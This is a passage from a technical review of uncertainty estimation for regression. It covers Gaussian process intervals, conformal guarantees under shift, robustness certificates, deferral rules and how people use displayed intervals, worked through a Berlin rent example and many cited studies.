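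*Implicit versus explicit Bayesian priors for epistemic uncertainty estimation* (Blattmann, Lindenmeyer and colleagues, 2025) derives this result for kernels that fall to zero with distance. It also shows that the prediction returns to the prior where the data are too noisy to carry any information about the function.

Suppose a model of Berlin rents has a length scale of 20 square metres, an average rent of €800, a signal standard deviation of €400 and a noise standard deviation of €137. The largest flat in the sample measures 178 square metres, so a 300-square-metre flat is more than six length scales from the nearest example. The model predicts a rent of €800 for it, with an interval of ±€829. This interval is almost three times as wide as the ±€286 for ordinary flats, so the agency would flag this flat among the first.

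The interval is still wrong if the flat rents for €3,000, which is more than five predicted standard deviations above the prediction. The prior scale comes from rents in the training sample, which doesn't show how high rents go outside it. A Gaussian process can therefore correctly flag an input as unfamiliar and still give it an interval that misses the outcome by a wide margin. It also cannot rank unfamiliar inputs once they have all reached the limit, so flats of 300 and 600 square metres get the same prediction and interval width.

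Adding a linear term to the kernel removes the limit on the variance, which then grows with the square of the distance from the data. The prediction also continues the trend in the data. The extrapolation helps if rents keep rising roughly in a straight line, but the variance reflects only uncertainty about the slope of that line and does not account for the possibility that the trend changes.

### When the inputs look the same but the outcomes change

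The interval width depends only on the inputs, so it does not change if all rents rise by 20% after training while the flats on offer stay the same. Suppose the 95% intervals were correct before the rise, extending €255 either side of the prediction for ordinary flats and €588 for large ones. After the rise, the predictions are too low by €144 for an ordinary flat predicted at €720 and by €360 for a large one predicted at €1,800. If the scatter stays the same, coverage falls to about 80% for ordinary flats and 78% for large ones.

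Haußmann and colleagues classify this as domain shift, a difference between the process that generated the training data and the one that generates the new data. They note that the size of the shift typically cannot be observed, and that more data from the old process do not reduce it. But new outcomes can reveal it. Among 100 ordinary flats let after the rise, about 20 rents would fall outside their intervals instead of the expected five, a difference too large to be due to chance.

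### Distance loses meaning with many input variables

It is easy to see which flats are far from the rest when the only variables are floor area and number of rooms, but much harder when there are a thousand variables. If each input consists of d independent standard normal variables, the squared distance between two random inputs averages 2d, with a standard deviation of √(8d). Its relative spread is therefore √(2/d), which is 100% for two variables. For 1,280 variables, the length of the protein embeddings described earlier, it is 4%, so almost every pair of inputs is about equally far apart.

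This makes the kernel values nearly equal too. With a squared exponential kernel whose squared length scale equals d, the number of input variables, the correlations between function values at random pairs of inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 when there are two variables. With 1,280 variables, 95% of them lie between 0.34 and 0.40. Every new input is then about equally correlated with the training data, so the interval widths hardly vary.

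A single extreme value also has little effect on an input's distance from the training data. If one of an input's 1,280 variables is five standard deviations from its average, the expected squared distance to a training input rises by 24. This increase is too small to notice because the squared distance averages 2,560 and normally varies by about 100.

Real variables are usually correlated, which makes the problem less severe than in this calculation. A separate length scale for each variable can also reduce the influence of irrelevant ones. But if a variable never changed in training, the model cannot learn from familiar inputs whether it will matter later.

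### A learned representation can hide the difference

Measuring distance between a network's learned features avoids some of these problems, but it can miss an unfamiliar input, such as the flat without a kitchen. *Distance-Aware Error for Spline Networks* (Ataei, Khojasteh and Dhiman, 2025) describes this as feature collapse, in which substantially different inputs have identical representations.

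One remedy is to limit how much the network can change the distances between inputs. An upper limit keeps similar inputs close together, and a lower limit prevents collapse by keeping different inputs apart. The spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process (SNGP) restricts the network's weights to do this and uses an approximate Gaussian process as its last layer.

Ataei and colleagues identify two remaining weaknesses. A Gaussian process on top of a network treats the learned features as fixed, so its variance excludes uncertainty about them. With SNGP's approximation, the model uncertainty can also shrink to zero given unlimited data, even at inputs far from all the training data, because the approximation represents the function with a fixed number of weights and enough data can determine them all. xGPR, the fast approximate Gaussian process from the protein studies, also uses a fixed number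 of random features, so it should have the same weakness.

Neural networks can imitate a Gaussian process's return to its prior far from the data. *PI3NN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) trains one network for the prediction and two more for the distances to the upper and lower limits. Before the last two are trained, their output-layer biases are set to a large value so that the intervals start wide. Training then narrows the intervals near the data but leaves them wider for unfamiliar inputs. In a Gaussian process, the prior variance determines how wide the intervals are far from the data, but PI3NN has no setting that does this.

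### Why conformal guarantees lapse

The conformal guarantee requires exchangeable data. If new inputs are harder than the calibration inputs, their errors tend to exceed most of the calibration errors, and the guarantee no longer holds. With normal errors and a large calibration set, doubling the typical error reduces the coverage of a 90% constant-width interval to 59%.

A change in the mix of inputs can be enough to lower the coverage of constant-width intervals. In the rent example, if the share of large flats rises from a tenth to a half, the overall coverage of the constant ±€300 interval falls from 95% to 83%. Input-dependent intervals that covered 95% of each group still cover 95% overall, so varying the width can protect coverage against this kind of shift as well as flag hard inputs.

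If the new mix is known, weighting the calibration errors can restore average coverage. Each large flat's error would count nine times as much as an ordinary flat's, which would widen the constant interval to about ±€494. Weighting cannot correct for kinds of flat absent from the calibration set, or for a general rise in rents.

### Tests outside the training data

Haußmann and colleagues compared a Gaussian process, a network with conformal intervals, a Bayesian neural network and an ensemble trained to make its members differ. They fitted each to a curve with one input, using training data from a limited range. Inside that range, all four had close to nominal coverage at every level tested. When the test included points outside the range, coverage for all four clearly departed from nominal, and the errors divided by their predicted standard deviations were too widely spread.

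They add that a Gaussian process with a carefully chosen kernel can outperform other methods slightly beyond the data, but that no method is reliable there without further assumptions. They tested coverage but did not measure whether the widest intervals still coincided with the largest errors.

Badkul and Xie (2025) measured this in a larger study, *Adaptive Individual Uncertainty under Out-Of-Distribution Shift with Expert-Routed Conformal Prediction*. They predicted how strongly small molecules bind to proteins, using 350,400 measured pairs. They split the data by scaffold, the core structure of a molecule, so that the test molecules would be unfamiliar types. The target coverage was 90%. Ranking error in the table is the area between the error-retention curve and the ideal curve, which is obtained by removing the largest errors first, so lower is better.

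| Intervals | Coverage | Average width | Ranking error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | 16% | 0.37 | 0.59 |
| Gaussian process on a network's residuals | 27% | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Distance between learned features | 64% | 2.01 | 0.74 |
| Conformal, nearly constant width | 91% | 3.97 | 0.80 |
| Conformal, scaled by signals from a mixture of networks | 91% | 4.03 and 4.76 | 0.64 and 0.58 |

The outcome is the base-10 logarithm of the binding constant, so the conformal intervals, which have nearly constant width, allow the binding constant to be almost a hundred times larger or smaller than predicted. The Gaussian process's intervals allow a factor of only 2.3. They covered 27% of the outcomes, so if the errors were normal, their standard deviation was about five times what the Gaussian process predicted.

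This comes close to the comparison that the protein and drug studies lacked, because it compares a Gaussian process's varying interval widths with a neural network's nearly constant ones. The Gaussian process ranked the errors only slightly better, with a ranking error of 0.74 against the network's 0.80. Dropout had the lowest coverage of all the methods but ranked the errors much better than either. The models also made different predictions, which affects their ranking errors.

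However, the Gaussian process was a weak version. It summarised about 210,000 training pairs through only 50 inducing points. That is as many pairs as the full 60% of the data set aside for training, so Badkul and Xie apparently fitted it to residuals on examples the network had already learned, which makes the noise estimate too low. They blame the assumption of constant normal noise, which did not suit these errors, and the fact that distances become harder to tell apart in many dimensions.

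The two versions in the table's last row scale the interval by either the disagreement among four small networks or the noise those networks predict. The paper's tables are inconsistent about which version ranked errors better, but both versions scored below the Gaussian process.

Conformal coverage was still 91%, although the shift had removed its guarantee. This is possibly because splitting by scaffold also put unfamiliar molecules in the calibration set, so the errors there were similar to those in the test set. With two other molecular representations, the scaled intervals covered 88% or 89%.

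### A clinical study that favoured the Gaussian process layer

Blattmann and colleagues tested how well SNGP, an ensemble of 500 networks and a Bayesian neural network predicted which of 7,664 men with prostate cancer would die of it within 13 years of diagnosis. 536 of the men died of it in that time. Under six-fold cross-validation, the three models were practically equal in accuracy and calibration.

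They then ranked the patients by model uncertainty and measured how well each model predicted for successive groups, each containing a third of the patients. SNGP's model uncertainty was higher where its predictions were worse, as it should be. The ensemble and the Bayesian network had higher model uncertainty where their predictions were better, so setting aside the patients they were most uncertain about would have made their average prediction worse.

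Blattmann and colleagues helped explain the reversal with an artificial data set in which the density of the data varied along one input and the randomness of the outcome varied along the other. SNGP's uncertainty followed the density. The other two models' uncertainty mostly followed the randomness, but in the wrong direction, and was highest where the outcome was nearly certain.

They trace this to the way classifiers turn a score, the log-odds, into a probability p. When p is near 0 or 1, a large change in the score hardly changes the training loss, so the models can disagree widely about the score. Under their approximation, the variance of the score is proportional to 1/(p(1 − p)), which is about 25 times as large at a probability of 1% as at 50%.

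Regression with squared error has no such effect, because an error of €50 adds the same amount to the loss at any predicted rent. The study is therefore good evidence that SNGP's variance tracks missing data, but weaker evidence that ensembles would fail in the same way in regression. All the patients came from one trial, so the study tested unusual patients within a familiar population. When Blattmann and colleagues instead ranked patients by total uncertainty, which they based on how far the prediction was from the average risk, all three models ranked them well.

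Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser (2025), in *Calibrated and uncertain?*, report a similar weakness in neural classifiers. All six methods they tested on three artificial data sets were reasonably well calibrated on the test data. But none of the four neural methods, which included an ensemble and dropout, consistently became more uncertain at inputs far from the training data. They caution against generalising beyond these data sets.

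### Corrupted inputs to an evaluation system

Conformal intervals can widen on damaged inputs if their scale depends on the input. *Towards a Reliable and Practical Eval Pipeline* (Nguyen and Ghose, 2026) presents a system that scores news article summaries from 1 to 5. A language model answers 16 to 24 yes-or-no questions about each summary, and a set of decision trees converts the answers into a score. The system scales its 90% conformal intervals by the predicted size of the error.

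Nguyen and Ghose imitated unfamiliar inputs by flipping 20%, 40% or 60% of the answers. The more answers they flipped, the wider the intervals became, while coverage on the unaltered test data stayed close to 90%. They say a Gaussian process would have been a convenient way to get uncertainty, but they chose trees because trees make scores easier to explain.

The test shows that the intervals widen when inputs are crudely damaged, but not whether they widen enough, because a randomly altered list of answers has no true score to compare with the interval. A real change, such as a new style of summary, may produce ordinary lists of answers, and the intervals would then stay narrow.

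### Can a deliberately altered input keep a narrow interval?

The interval's width measures how similar the reported input is to the training data, so it may not reveal that someone has falsified an input to get a wrong prediction. Suppose a landlord reports a flat of 67 square metres as 75. The predicted rent rises by perhaps €85, but the interval hardly widens, because flats of 75 square metres are common in the training data.

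Researchers have mostly studied adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a classifier choose the wrong category. An early study, *How Wrong Am I?* (Grosse, Pfaff and colleagues, 2017), found that the uncertainty of Gaussian processes often changed on these inputs, and that even simple thresholds rejected the altered inputs in many scenarios.

Grosse, Smith and colleagues (2018) showed in *The Limitations of Model Uncertainty in Adversarial Settings* that slightly altering an input can make a Gaussian process classifier confidently misclassify it, with uncertainty no higher than before. They tested this on spam detection and small image tasks. Bayesian neural networks also misclassified many of the same inputs with low uncertainty. They concluded that these uncertainty measures cannot serve as a defence against adversarial inputs.

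The two findings are compatible because uncertainty can reveal alterations made without regard to it and can still miss those that take it into account. Both findings concern classification, but the reason applies to regression too. A small change to the input may barely affect the posterior variance, but it can change the prediction considerably where the function is steep.

### What a certificate bounds

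A certificate is a mathematical guarantee about every input within a stated region around a given one, such as all floor areas between 65 and 69 square metres. Checking inputs one at a time is not enough. Cardelli, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness Guarantees for Bayesian Inference with Gaussian Processes*, give the example of ten independent points that are each safe with 85% probability, but all safe together with only about 20% probability.

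Their certificate limits the probability that a function drawn from the posterior falls by more than δ anywhere in the region. The bound is

exp( −η² / 2ξ )

where ξ is the largest variance of the difference between the function at the original input and at any other input in the region. To get η, they start with δ and subtract the largest fall in the mean prediction, then subtract a term that grows with the size of the region and the roughness of the function. If η is not positive, the certificate gives no bound.

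That last term is always at least 8.1 times √ξ, so the bound weakens quickly as uncertainty about the function grows. When δ is €100, the largest fall in the mean is €30 and the last term is as small as possible, the probability is below one in ten million if √ξ is €5. The bound rises to roughly one in six if √ξ is €7, and there is no bound if it is €9.

Cardelli and colleagues illustrated this with a regression on 128 points and two inputs. The bounds were lower at the centre of the data, where the function was flat and the variance low, than at a point where the mean changed quickly and the variance was high. Comparison with 10,000 sampled functions suggested that the bound was also looser at the second point.

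For three test images of handwritten digits, one study computed the highest variance that permitted changes to a small patch could produce, relative to the variance at the original image. This ratio rose with more training data, which makes altered images easier to notice. It fell quickly to a low level for kernels that correspond to networks with more layers. Even when the ratio is high, it describes only the change with the highest variance, and other permitted changes may produce a much lower variance.

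In *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Gaussian Processes* (2021), Patanè, Blaas and colleagues instead compute lower and upper limits on the posterior mean and variance throughout the region. Their algorithm divides the region into pieces and tightens the limits until they are as close to the true extremes as the user requires. In regression, these limits can certify that no permitted change to the input moves the prediction by more than a chosen amount. The lower limit on the variance also shows how narrow the interval could be after such a change.

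The computation required can grow exponentially with the number of input variables, so the image analysis covered only small patches. A certificate also doesn't show whether the prediction is correct. A model that predicts €800 for every flat would pass any stability test, because its prediction never changes.

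## Setting the rule for deferring a prediction

An error-retention curve shows how the average error falls as a user defers the predictions with the widest intervals, but it doesn't show how many to defer. That depends on how many cases a reviewer can handle, what each review costs, and how accurate the reviewer is.

### Why the highest variance goes first

Denis, Hebiri and Zaoui (2020), in *Regression with reject option and application to kNN*, derived the best rule for a simple version of the problem, where the model may decline to predict for a fixed share of inputs, say 10%, and aims for the lowest mean squared error on the rest. The rule is to predict the true average outcome at each input and reject the 10% of inputs with the highest conditional variance, which is the spread of outcomes around that average.

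When the prediction is the true average, each accepted input adds its own variance to the expected squared error. If a policy keeps an input with variance 9 and rejects one with variance 1, swapping the two lowers the error without changing the number of rejections. Once the policy rejects the inputs with the highest variances, no swap can lower the error further.

The proof assumes squared error and a modeller who knows the true average and variance at every input. It also assumes that no sizeable group of inputs shares exactly the same variance. If half the inputs had variance 1 and half had variance 9, a policy that rejects 10% would have to pick among equally hard inputs. Denis and colleagues avoid such ties in their experiments by adding a tiny random number to each estimated variance. The setting also does not cover what happens to an input after rejection.

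A model's predictions differ from the true average outcome, so *When No-Rejection Learning is Consistent for Regression with Rejection* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses the model's expected squared error at the input instead of the noise variance alone. Interval widths used for deferral should therefore reflect both model uncertainty and noise.

A different measure of error can change the order in which inputs are rejected. Dombry and Zaoui (2025), in *Distributional regression with reject option*, score the whole predicted distribution with the continuous ranked probability score, which measures how far the distribution lies from the outcome. The best rule then rejects the inputs whose outcome distribution has the highest entropy, defined here as the integral of F(1 − F), where F is the cumulative distribution function. For a normal distribution, this entropy is 0.56 times the standard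 deviation, so the order stays the same.

Rare extreme outcomes can reverse the order. Suppose flat A's rent is normally distributed with a standard deviation of €300, and flat B's is certain except for a 1% chance of being €10,000 higher. B has the larger standard deviation, at €995, but its entropy under the ranked probability score is only €99, compared with €169 for A. B should therefore go to review first if predictions are scored by squared error, and A if they are scored by the ranked probability score.

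### When the variance estimate is poor

Denis and colleagues also calculated how much loss imperfect estimates add. This extra loss has two parts. The first is the squared gap between the prediction and the true average on accepted inputs. The second is |σ²(x) − λ| for each input that the policy puts on the wrong side of the rejection threshold, where λ is the variance at that threshold. With a threshold of 4, accepting an input with variance 9 adds 5 to the loss and rejecting one with variance 1 adds 3, but putting an input with variance 4.1 on the wrong side adds only 0.1. The estimates therefore need to be accurate enough to separate clearly easy inputs from clearly hard ones, and small errors near the threshold do little harm.

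In practice, Denis and colleagues fit one model to the outcomes and a second to the squared errors. They tested this on 546 measurements of chemicals' toxicity to fish and 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections. On the wing data, a random forest's squared error halved when it rejected half the inputs. On the fish data, a support vector machine's error did not fall steadily as it rejected more. They suspected that its variance estimates were the cause. When they kept its predictions but took the variances from a random forest, the error fell as expected.

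Variance estimates are least reliable where training data are scarce. Noskov, Fishkov and Panov (2023), in *Selective Nonparametric Regression via Testing*, therefore accept a prediction only if a statistical test shows that the variance is below the threshold. If the estimate gives equal weight to m neighbouring training points, and the test has a 5% error rate, the condition is

estimated variance ≤ λ × ( 1 − 1.645 × √(2/m) )

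With 50 neighbours, the model accepts a prediction only if the estimated variance is below 67% of the threshold. With ten, the variance must be below 26%, and with five or fewer the model always defers, however low the estimate.

Noskov and colleagues tested this on the wing data after sorting by angle of attack, so the test set contained many angles that were rare in training. At the same acceptance rate, the cautious rule gave a lower squared error than comparing the estimate with the threshold. However, the cautious rule cannot reach an acceptance rate near 100%, because it rejects every input in a sparse region. A Gaussian process with a separate noise process has a similar safeguard in its posterior variance.

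### A threshold from a budget or from costs

A review team with limited time can set the threshold from its budget. Li and colleagues give a procedure that needs no outcomes:

1. Collect m recent inputs that the model did not train on, and compute the interval width for each.
2. For a budget that allows a share γ of inputs to go to review, calculate (1 − γ)(m + 1) and round up to a whole number k.
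3. Use the k-th smallest width as the threshold, and defer every new input with a wider interval.

With 199 flats and a 10% budget, k is 0.9 × 200 = 180. On average, the model then defers at most 10% of new flats. This bound follows from the counting argument behind split conformal prediction, so it also requires new inputs to resemble the recent ones. If unusual flats become more common, more flats will exceed the threshold and the team will get more cases than it planned for.

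When the team can expand, it is better to base the rule on costs. Li and colleagues count the squared error as the loss for each accepted input and a fixed cost c as the loss for each deferred one. The best rule defers an input when its expected squared error exceeds c. Suppose a letting agency considers a valuer's visit as costly as a €200 error, and the valuer is always right. Then c is 200² = 40,000, and the agency should send a valuer when the predicted standard deviation is above €200, which means a 95% interval wider than ±€392. With the correct intervals of ±€255 for ordinary flats and ±€588 for large ones, the agency would rightly send a valuer only to the large flats. A constant interval of ±€300 would never lead it to send one.

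A budget rule uses only the order of the widths, but a cost rule also depends on their scale. If every width were twice what it should be, the budget rule would defer the same flats, but the cost rule would send valuers to the ordinary flats too, because their intervals would extend €510.

Deferral rules can easily do worse than deferring every prediction. Li and colleagues compared several methods on eight data sets, counting each deferral as a fixed loss of 2. Only one method had a lower average loss on all eight than deferring everything would. That method trained a network on all the data, then estimated the expected error at a new input from the errors on similar validation examples.

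### The expert's errors count too

A fixed cost per deferral ignores differences in the quality of expert reviews. Suppose the model's errors have a standard deviation of 1 on the easy half of the inputs and 3 on the hard half. The loss is the squared error plus a consultation cost of 1 for each deferred input. If the expert's errors have a standard deviation of 2 on every input, a deferred input has an expected loss of 2² + 1 = 5, compared with the model's own expected loss of 1 on easy inputs and 9 on hard ones.

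| Policy | Average loss, expert's error 2 everywhere | Average loss, expert's error 3.5 on hard inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Never defer | 5 | 5 |
| Always defer | 5 | 9.13 |
| Defer a random half | 5 | 7.06 |
| Defer the hard group | 3 | 7.13 |
| Defer the easy group | 7 | 7 |

In the first column, the model and the expert are equally good overall, so the entire gain from deferral comes from knowing which inputs are hard. Constant widths don't show which inputs are hard, so the average loss stays at 5. Imperfect widths give part of the gain. If the deferred half contains a share q of the hard inputs, the average loss is 7 − 4q, which is 3.8 when q is 80%. When q is below 50%, the loss is above 5, so deferring is worse than not deferring.

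In the second column, the expert also struggles with hard inputs. A deferred hard input has an expected loss of 3.5² + 1 = 13.25, compared with the model's 9. The model's widths are as accurate as before, but deferring the widest intervals raises the average loss from 5 to about 7.1, and the best policy is never to defer.

The rule therefore needs the expert's error as well as the model's. It should defer an input when

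model's expected squared error > expert's expected squared error + consultation cost

If the budget covers only some deferrals, the inputs to defer first are those with the largest difference between the two sides. In the rent example, a flat of 170 square metres may be hard for the valuer too, if few such flats have been let. The valuer's error may also change if they see the model's interval first.

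Applying this rule requires an estimate of how large the expert's errors are. If the expert has judged 50 hard inputs whose outcomes later became known, the estimated standard deviation of their errors will usually be within about 20% of the true value, which is accurate enough to distinguish a standard deviation of 2 from one of 3.5.

Learning to defer builds this comparison into training. A model trains on examples that include the experts' answers, and learns both to predict and to choose between its prediction and an expert's. Bary, Macq and Petit (2025) report in *No Need for Learning to Defer?* that the first version, from 2018, compared the model's confidence with the human's and depended on accurate estimates of the human's uncertainty. Later work improved the training loss and extended the approach to several experts.

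Its main drawback is the number of expert answers it requires. In Bary and colleagues' experiments, standard methods needed 8,000 labels from each expert for a set of skin images and 50,000 for a set of everyday objects. The model also has to be retrained when the team changes. Their alternative uses a conformal predictor that lists the plausible categories for an image. If there is only one, the system accepts it. Otherwise, it chooses the expert who has been most accurate at telling those categories apart. This took 840 labels per expert for the skin images and 1,500 for the everyday objects. The method is for classification, but the same idea would work in regression if the system recorded each expert's past squared errors by type of input.

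### Letting a Gaussian process decide when to simulate

Engineers have long used Gaussian processes to decide when to run a slow simulation. A typical task is to estimate the probability that a structure fails under random loads and material strengths. The simulator returns a number that is zero or below if the structure fails. In active kriging, the engineer draws perhaps 10,000 random inputs, simulates a few, and fits a Gaussian process to the results. The engineer then uses the Gaussian process to classify the remaining inputs as safe or failing, except for those deferred to the simulator. The simulator's output is correct by definition, and each new result also improves the Gaussian process.

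The classic rule computes

U(x) = | predicted value | / posterior standard deviation

and simulates the input with the smallest U. It stops when every U is at least 2, at which point, according to the model, each classification has at most a 2.3% chance of being wrong. A second rule, expected feasibility, favours inputs whose true value probably lies close to zero.

Both rules rely on the Gaussian process's variance being right. Jaber, Chabridon and Mougeot (2026), in *AK-MCS-C²*, replace that variance with 90% conformal intervals built by the jackknife+ method or its more cautious variant. Among the inputs whose interval contains zero, they simulate the one with the widest interval. They stop when at most one input in a thousand is still ambiguous. They repeated each run 50 times, starting with 20 simulations each time. The table gives the median number of simulator runs and, in brackets,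 the median error in the estimated failure probability.

| Test problem | Smallest U | Expected feasibility | Jackknife+ | Cautious variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four failure modes, easier version | 59 (−0.2%) | 51 (+2.0%) | 58 (+0.9%) | 66 (+0.9%) |
| Four failure modes, harder version | 47 (−8.1%) | 47 (−3.6%) | 47 (−3.6%) | 53 (−5.8%) |
| Many separate failure regions | 409 (−25.7%) | 564 (+0.7%) | 525 (+0.6%) | 541 (−0.3%) |
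| Oscillator with six inputs | 118 (−1.7%) | 32 (+5.5%) | 99 (−1.5%) | 105 (−1.5%) |

Every rule needed far fewer than 10,000 simulations. The rules differed most on the problem with many separate failure regions, where the U rule missed a quarter of the failure probability. The posterior variance had become very small around the explored regions, so the rule stopped before finding whole failure regions elsewhere. On the other problems, the conformal rules had no clear advantage over both classic rules.

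Choosing the training inputs adaptively also weakens the conformal guarantee, because the inputs no longer resemble a random sample. The jackknife+ guarantee here is 80% coverage, but final coverage on the two problems with four failure modes was 74% and 75%. The cautious variant stayed between 89% and 97%. Every rule used a Gaussian process, so the study shows how to act on that model's uncertainty but not whether a neural network's would have worked as well.

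### Deferring only when the decision is in doubt

If the letting agency only needs to know whether a rent exceeds €1,000, it can use constant-width intervals to decide which predictions to defer, but varying the widths can avoid some visits by a valuer. The constant-width interval for the ordinary flat reached €1,020, so the agency would have to send a valuer. The input-dependent interval stopped at €975, so no visit would be needed. With either method, the large flat's interval stays above €1,000.

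Tan, Rangwala and Maddix (2026), in *Threshold-Aware Conformal Routing*, use this rule to decide when a neural network can replace an engineering simulator. If the conformal interval lies entirely on one side of the limit, the system accepts the network's decision. Otherwise, it runs the simulator. An accepted decision can be wrong only if the interval misses the true value, so with 90% coverage, at most 10% of all inputs can lead to an undetected wrong decision.

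The method trains the network to output a scale for each interval, with a penalty on width that is up to 17 times stronger near the limit than far from it. Calibration then sets the overall width as usual. The table shows the percentage of test inputs that each method sent to the simulator when the limit was the 70th percentile of the training values.

| Quantity | Constant width | Quantile regression | Ensemble disagreement | Threshold-aware |
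|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congestion on a computer chip | 46.4 | 65.9 | 50.5 | 11.6 |
| Pressure in a steady flow | 14.8 | 12.5 | 8.3 | 12.7 |
| Lift of a wing section | 19.8 | 19.1 | 28.0 | 7.4 |
| Drag of a simplified car body | 31.7 | 27.9 | 29.7 | 25.7 |
| Drag of a car | 46.4 | 38.3 | 48.6 | 34.7 |
| Stress in a beam | 9.4 | 7.8 | 14.2 | 5.7 |

The threshold-aware method needed 14% to 75% fewer simulations than constant-width intervals. Part of this gain came from better predictions. On the chip data, its average error was less than a third of the constant-width network's. To isolate the effect of the extra penalty near the limit, Tan and colleagues tested a version with the same training but without that penalty. Its predictions were about as accurate as the full method's, but the full method needed 10% to 24% fewer simulations on four data sets. On the two drag data sets, the difference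 was within the variation between runs.

The savings came with slightly more undetected wrong decisions on five of the six data sets. The rate of these errors remained low, at 2.4% for the simplified car body and at most 0.6% for the other data sets.

Varying widths did not always make deferral more efficient. Ensemble widths led to more simulations than constant widths on four of the six data sets. Quantile regression led to fewer than constant widths on five, but 42% more on the chip data, where its predictions were also less accurate. The widths that led to the fewest simulations were deliberately made narrow near the limit, whether or not the inputs there were easy, so widths trained for a particular decision may no longer flag hard inputs in general.

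### Learning to abstain

A network can also learn directly which inputs to refuse. Rubi and Katz (2026), in *Selective Prediction Intervals*, train one network to output an interval, a prediction inside it, and two acceptance scores. The network is trained to give a low first score where the interval is likely to miss the outcome, and a low second score where the prediction is likely to be at the wrong place within the interval. The system answers only if both scores are high enough.

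They compared this with refusing the predictions with the widest intervals on 18 data sets. For each kind of failure, they measured the chance that a randomly chosen failure had a wider interval than a randomly chosen success, so 0.5 means width is uninformative. This chance was 0.72 for large prediction errors among the outcomes that the intervals covered, but 0.38 for intervals that missed the outcome, which means that narrower intervals missed more often.

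Correct 95% intervals would miss equally often at every width, so their widths would score 0.5 at detecting misses. A score of 0.38 suggests that these intervals exaggerated the differences between inputs, an error that a user could partly fix. Rubi and Katz instead conclude that width is the wrong signal for detecting misses.

With the predictor held fixed, deferring predictions by a learned score worked better than deferring by interval width on all 18 data sets. Each interval's loss was its width plus 40 times any distance by which it missed the outcome. The learned score closed a median of 87% of the gap between width and a perfect selector that knew the actual losses. Disagreement within an ensemble of five networks did worse than the learned score on every data set where the two could be compared, and it usually did worse than the ensemble's own interval widths.

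Rejecting about 45% of inputs reduced the typical error by a median of 31%, compared with an ordinary interval network that made a prediction for every input. The new system also had a lower error than SelectiveNet, an earlier network that learns to abstain but gives no intervals, on 14 of the 18 data sets. SelectiveNet was more accurate at estimating ages from photographs, with an average error of 6.3 years against 7.6. The new system's advantage over interval width was smallest where the noise was nearly constant.

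Researchers disagree about whether to train the predictor and the abstention rule together. In Rubi and Katz's tests, adding an acceptance score to an already trained network was a median of 5.6% worse than joint training. Li and colleagues argue for training the predictor on all the data first, because if training ignores the inputs the network would reject, the network may never learn to predict them well. When they allowed 30% of inputs to be rejected, separate training was clearly better on two of the four data sets they highlight, joint training was better on one, and the two methods performed almost equally on the fourth.

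### Coverage among the accepted inputs

Intervals that cover 95% of all outcomes may not cover 95% of the outcomes that remain after deferral. For example, if coverage is 92% in the narrower half of the intervals and 98% in the wider half, overall coverage is 95%. If the user defers the predictions in the wider half, coverage of the rest is only 92%.

This happened in Rubi and Katz's tests. When they accepted about 70% of inputs by width, median coverage among the accepted inputs was 88.7%, against a target of 95%. With the learned scores it was 94.6%. Neither method guarantees coverage on the accepted inputs. Coverage can also be higher among the accepted inputs than overall. In the rent example, constant intervals of ±€300 cover 95% of all flats, but 98% of those that remain after the agency defers the large ones.

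Tan and colleagues' limit on wrong decisions has the same weakness, because it is a share of all inputs. For car drag, the system sent 34.7% of inputs to the simulator, so a 10% limit over all inputs allows wrong decisions on up to 15% of the inputs that the network decided itself, although the actual rate was under 1%.

The remedy is to set the deferral rule first, then calibrate the intervals only on the calibration examples it accepts. New accepted inputs then resemble the examples used for calibration, so the usual coverage guarantee applies to them. If the rule defers 30% of 1,000 calibration examples, 700 remain, which is plenty for 95% intervals.

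### When deferral makes predictions worse for a subgroup

Deferral can lower the overall error while raising it for some groups. Shah, Bu and colleagues (2021), in *Selective Regression Under Fairness Criteria*, found this when predicting annual medical expenses for 662 women and 338 men. As the model deferred more of its least certain predictions, the error fell for the remaining women but rose for the remaining men. The test set contained only about 200 people, so the results at high deferral rates are based on few men.

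An artificial example shows how this can happen. Two inputs are each spread evenly between 0 and 1, and 90% of people belong to the majority. The noise variance is 0.1x₁ + 0.15x₂ for the majority and 0.1x₁ + 0.15(1 − x₂) for the minority. If the model is not given group membership, its variance estimate mostly follows the majority, so it is most confident when both inputs are near zero. Before any deferral, the average noise variance is 0.125 in both groups. As the model defers more predictions, keeping only the most confident ones, the average falls towards zero for the majority and rises towards 0.15 for the minority.

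Shah and colleagues prove that deferral reduces the error in every group if people with the same features have the same average outcome and the same variance in every group. They train networks to come closer to this condition, using group membership only during training. On the medical data, this training reduced the men's average error over all deferral rates by 31% with one method and 62% with another, though the second figure varied greatly between runs. On data on crime rates in US communities, it reduced the error for communities with a larger Black population by about 15% but increased it for the others.

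A Gaussian process with constant noise can create a different imbalance, because its intervals are wider for groups with few similar training examples. It will defer these groups' cases more often, so they will bear more of any delay or cost of review. An agency can check for both problems by comparing each group's deferral rate, and its error and interval coverage on accepted inputs, at the threshold the agency plans to use.

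## Whether people defer better when they see the interval

The deferral rules described so far let the system withhold a prediction and pass the case on. Often, though, the system shows every prediction and the user decides how much to rely on it, as when a letting agent sees a predicted rent with its interval. The interval's width then helps only if the agent reads it correctly and acts on it.

If showing the interval works, people will rely more on the model where it is accurate and less where it is not, and their final estimates will improve. A uniform rise or fall in reliance would not count as success.

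The right amount of reliance also depends on how accurate the person is. If the agent's errors and the model's are independent, and neither is biased, the most accurate combination gives the model a weight of

(agent's error)² / ( (agent's error)² + (model's error)² )

where the errors are standard deviations. Take an agent whose own errors have a standard deviation of €300 for every flat. The model's are €130 for ordinary flats and €300 for large ones, so the best weights are 84% and 50%. An agent who ignores the width and uses the best single weight, 79%, has a typical error of €138. Using both weights reduces it to €132 overall, and from €245 to €212 on the large flats. Even perfect use of perfect widths therefore improves the overall error by only about 5% here, which a small experiment could easily miss.

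A less accurate agent, with errors of €500, should still give the model a weight of 74% on the large flats, so it can be right to rely heavily on a prediction even when its interval is wide.

### Five displays for the same rents

McGrath, Mehta and colleagues (2020), in *When Does Uncertainty Matter?*, asked 95 people, mainly students and researchers, to estimate monthly rents in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Participants knew only each apartment's floor area and number of bedrooms. They estimated the rent, saw the model's prediction, and then estimated again. They learned the true rent for three practice apartments, then judged seven more without feedback.

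Each participant saw one of five displays, chosen at random. One showed only the prediction. The other four also showed a curve with the prediction marked at its mean. One of these was a bell curve with a standard deviation of $80. The other three were a bell curve, a skewed curve and a curve with two peaks, each with a standard deviation of $250.
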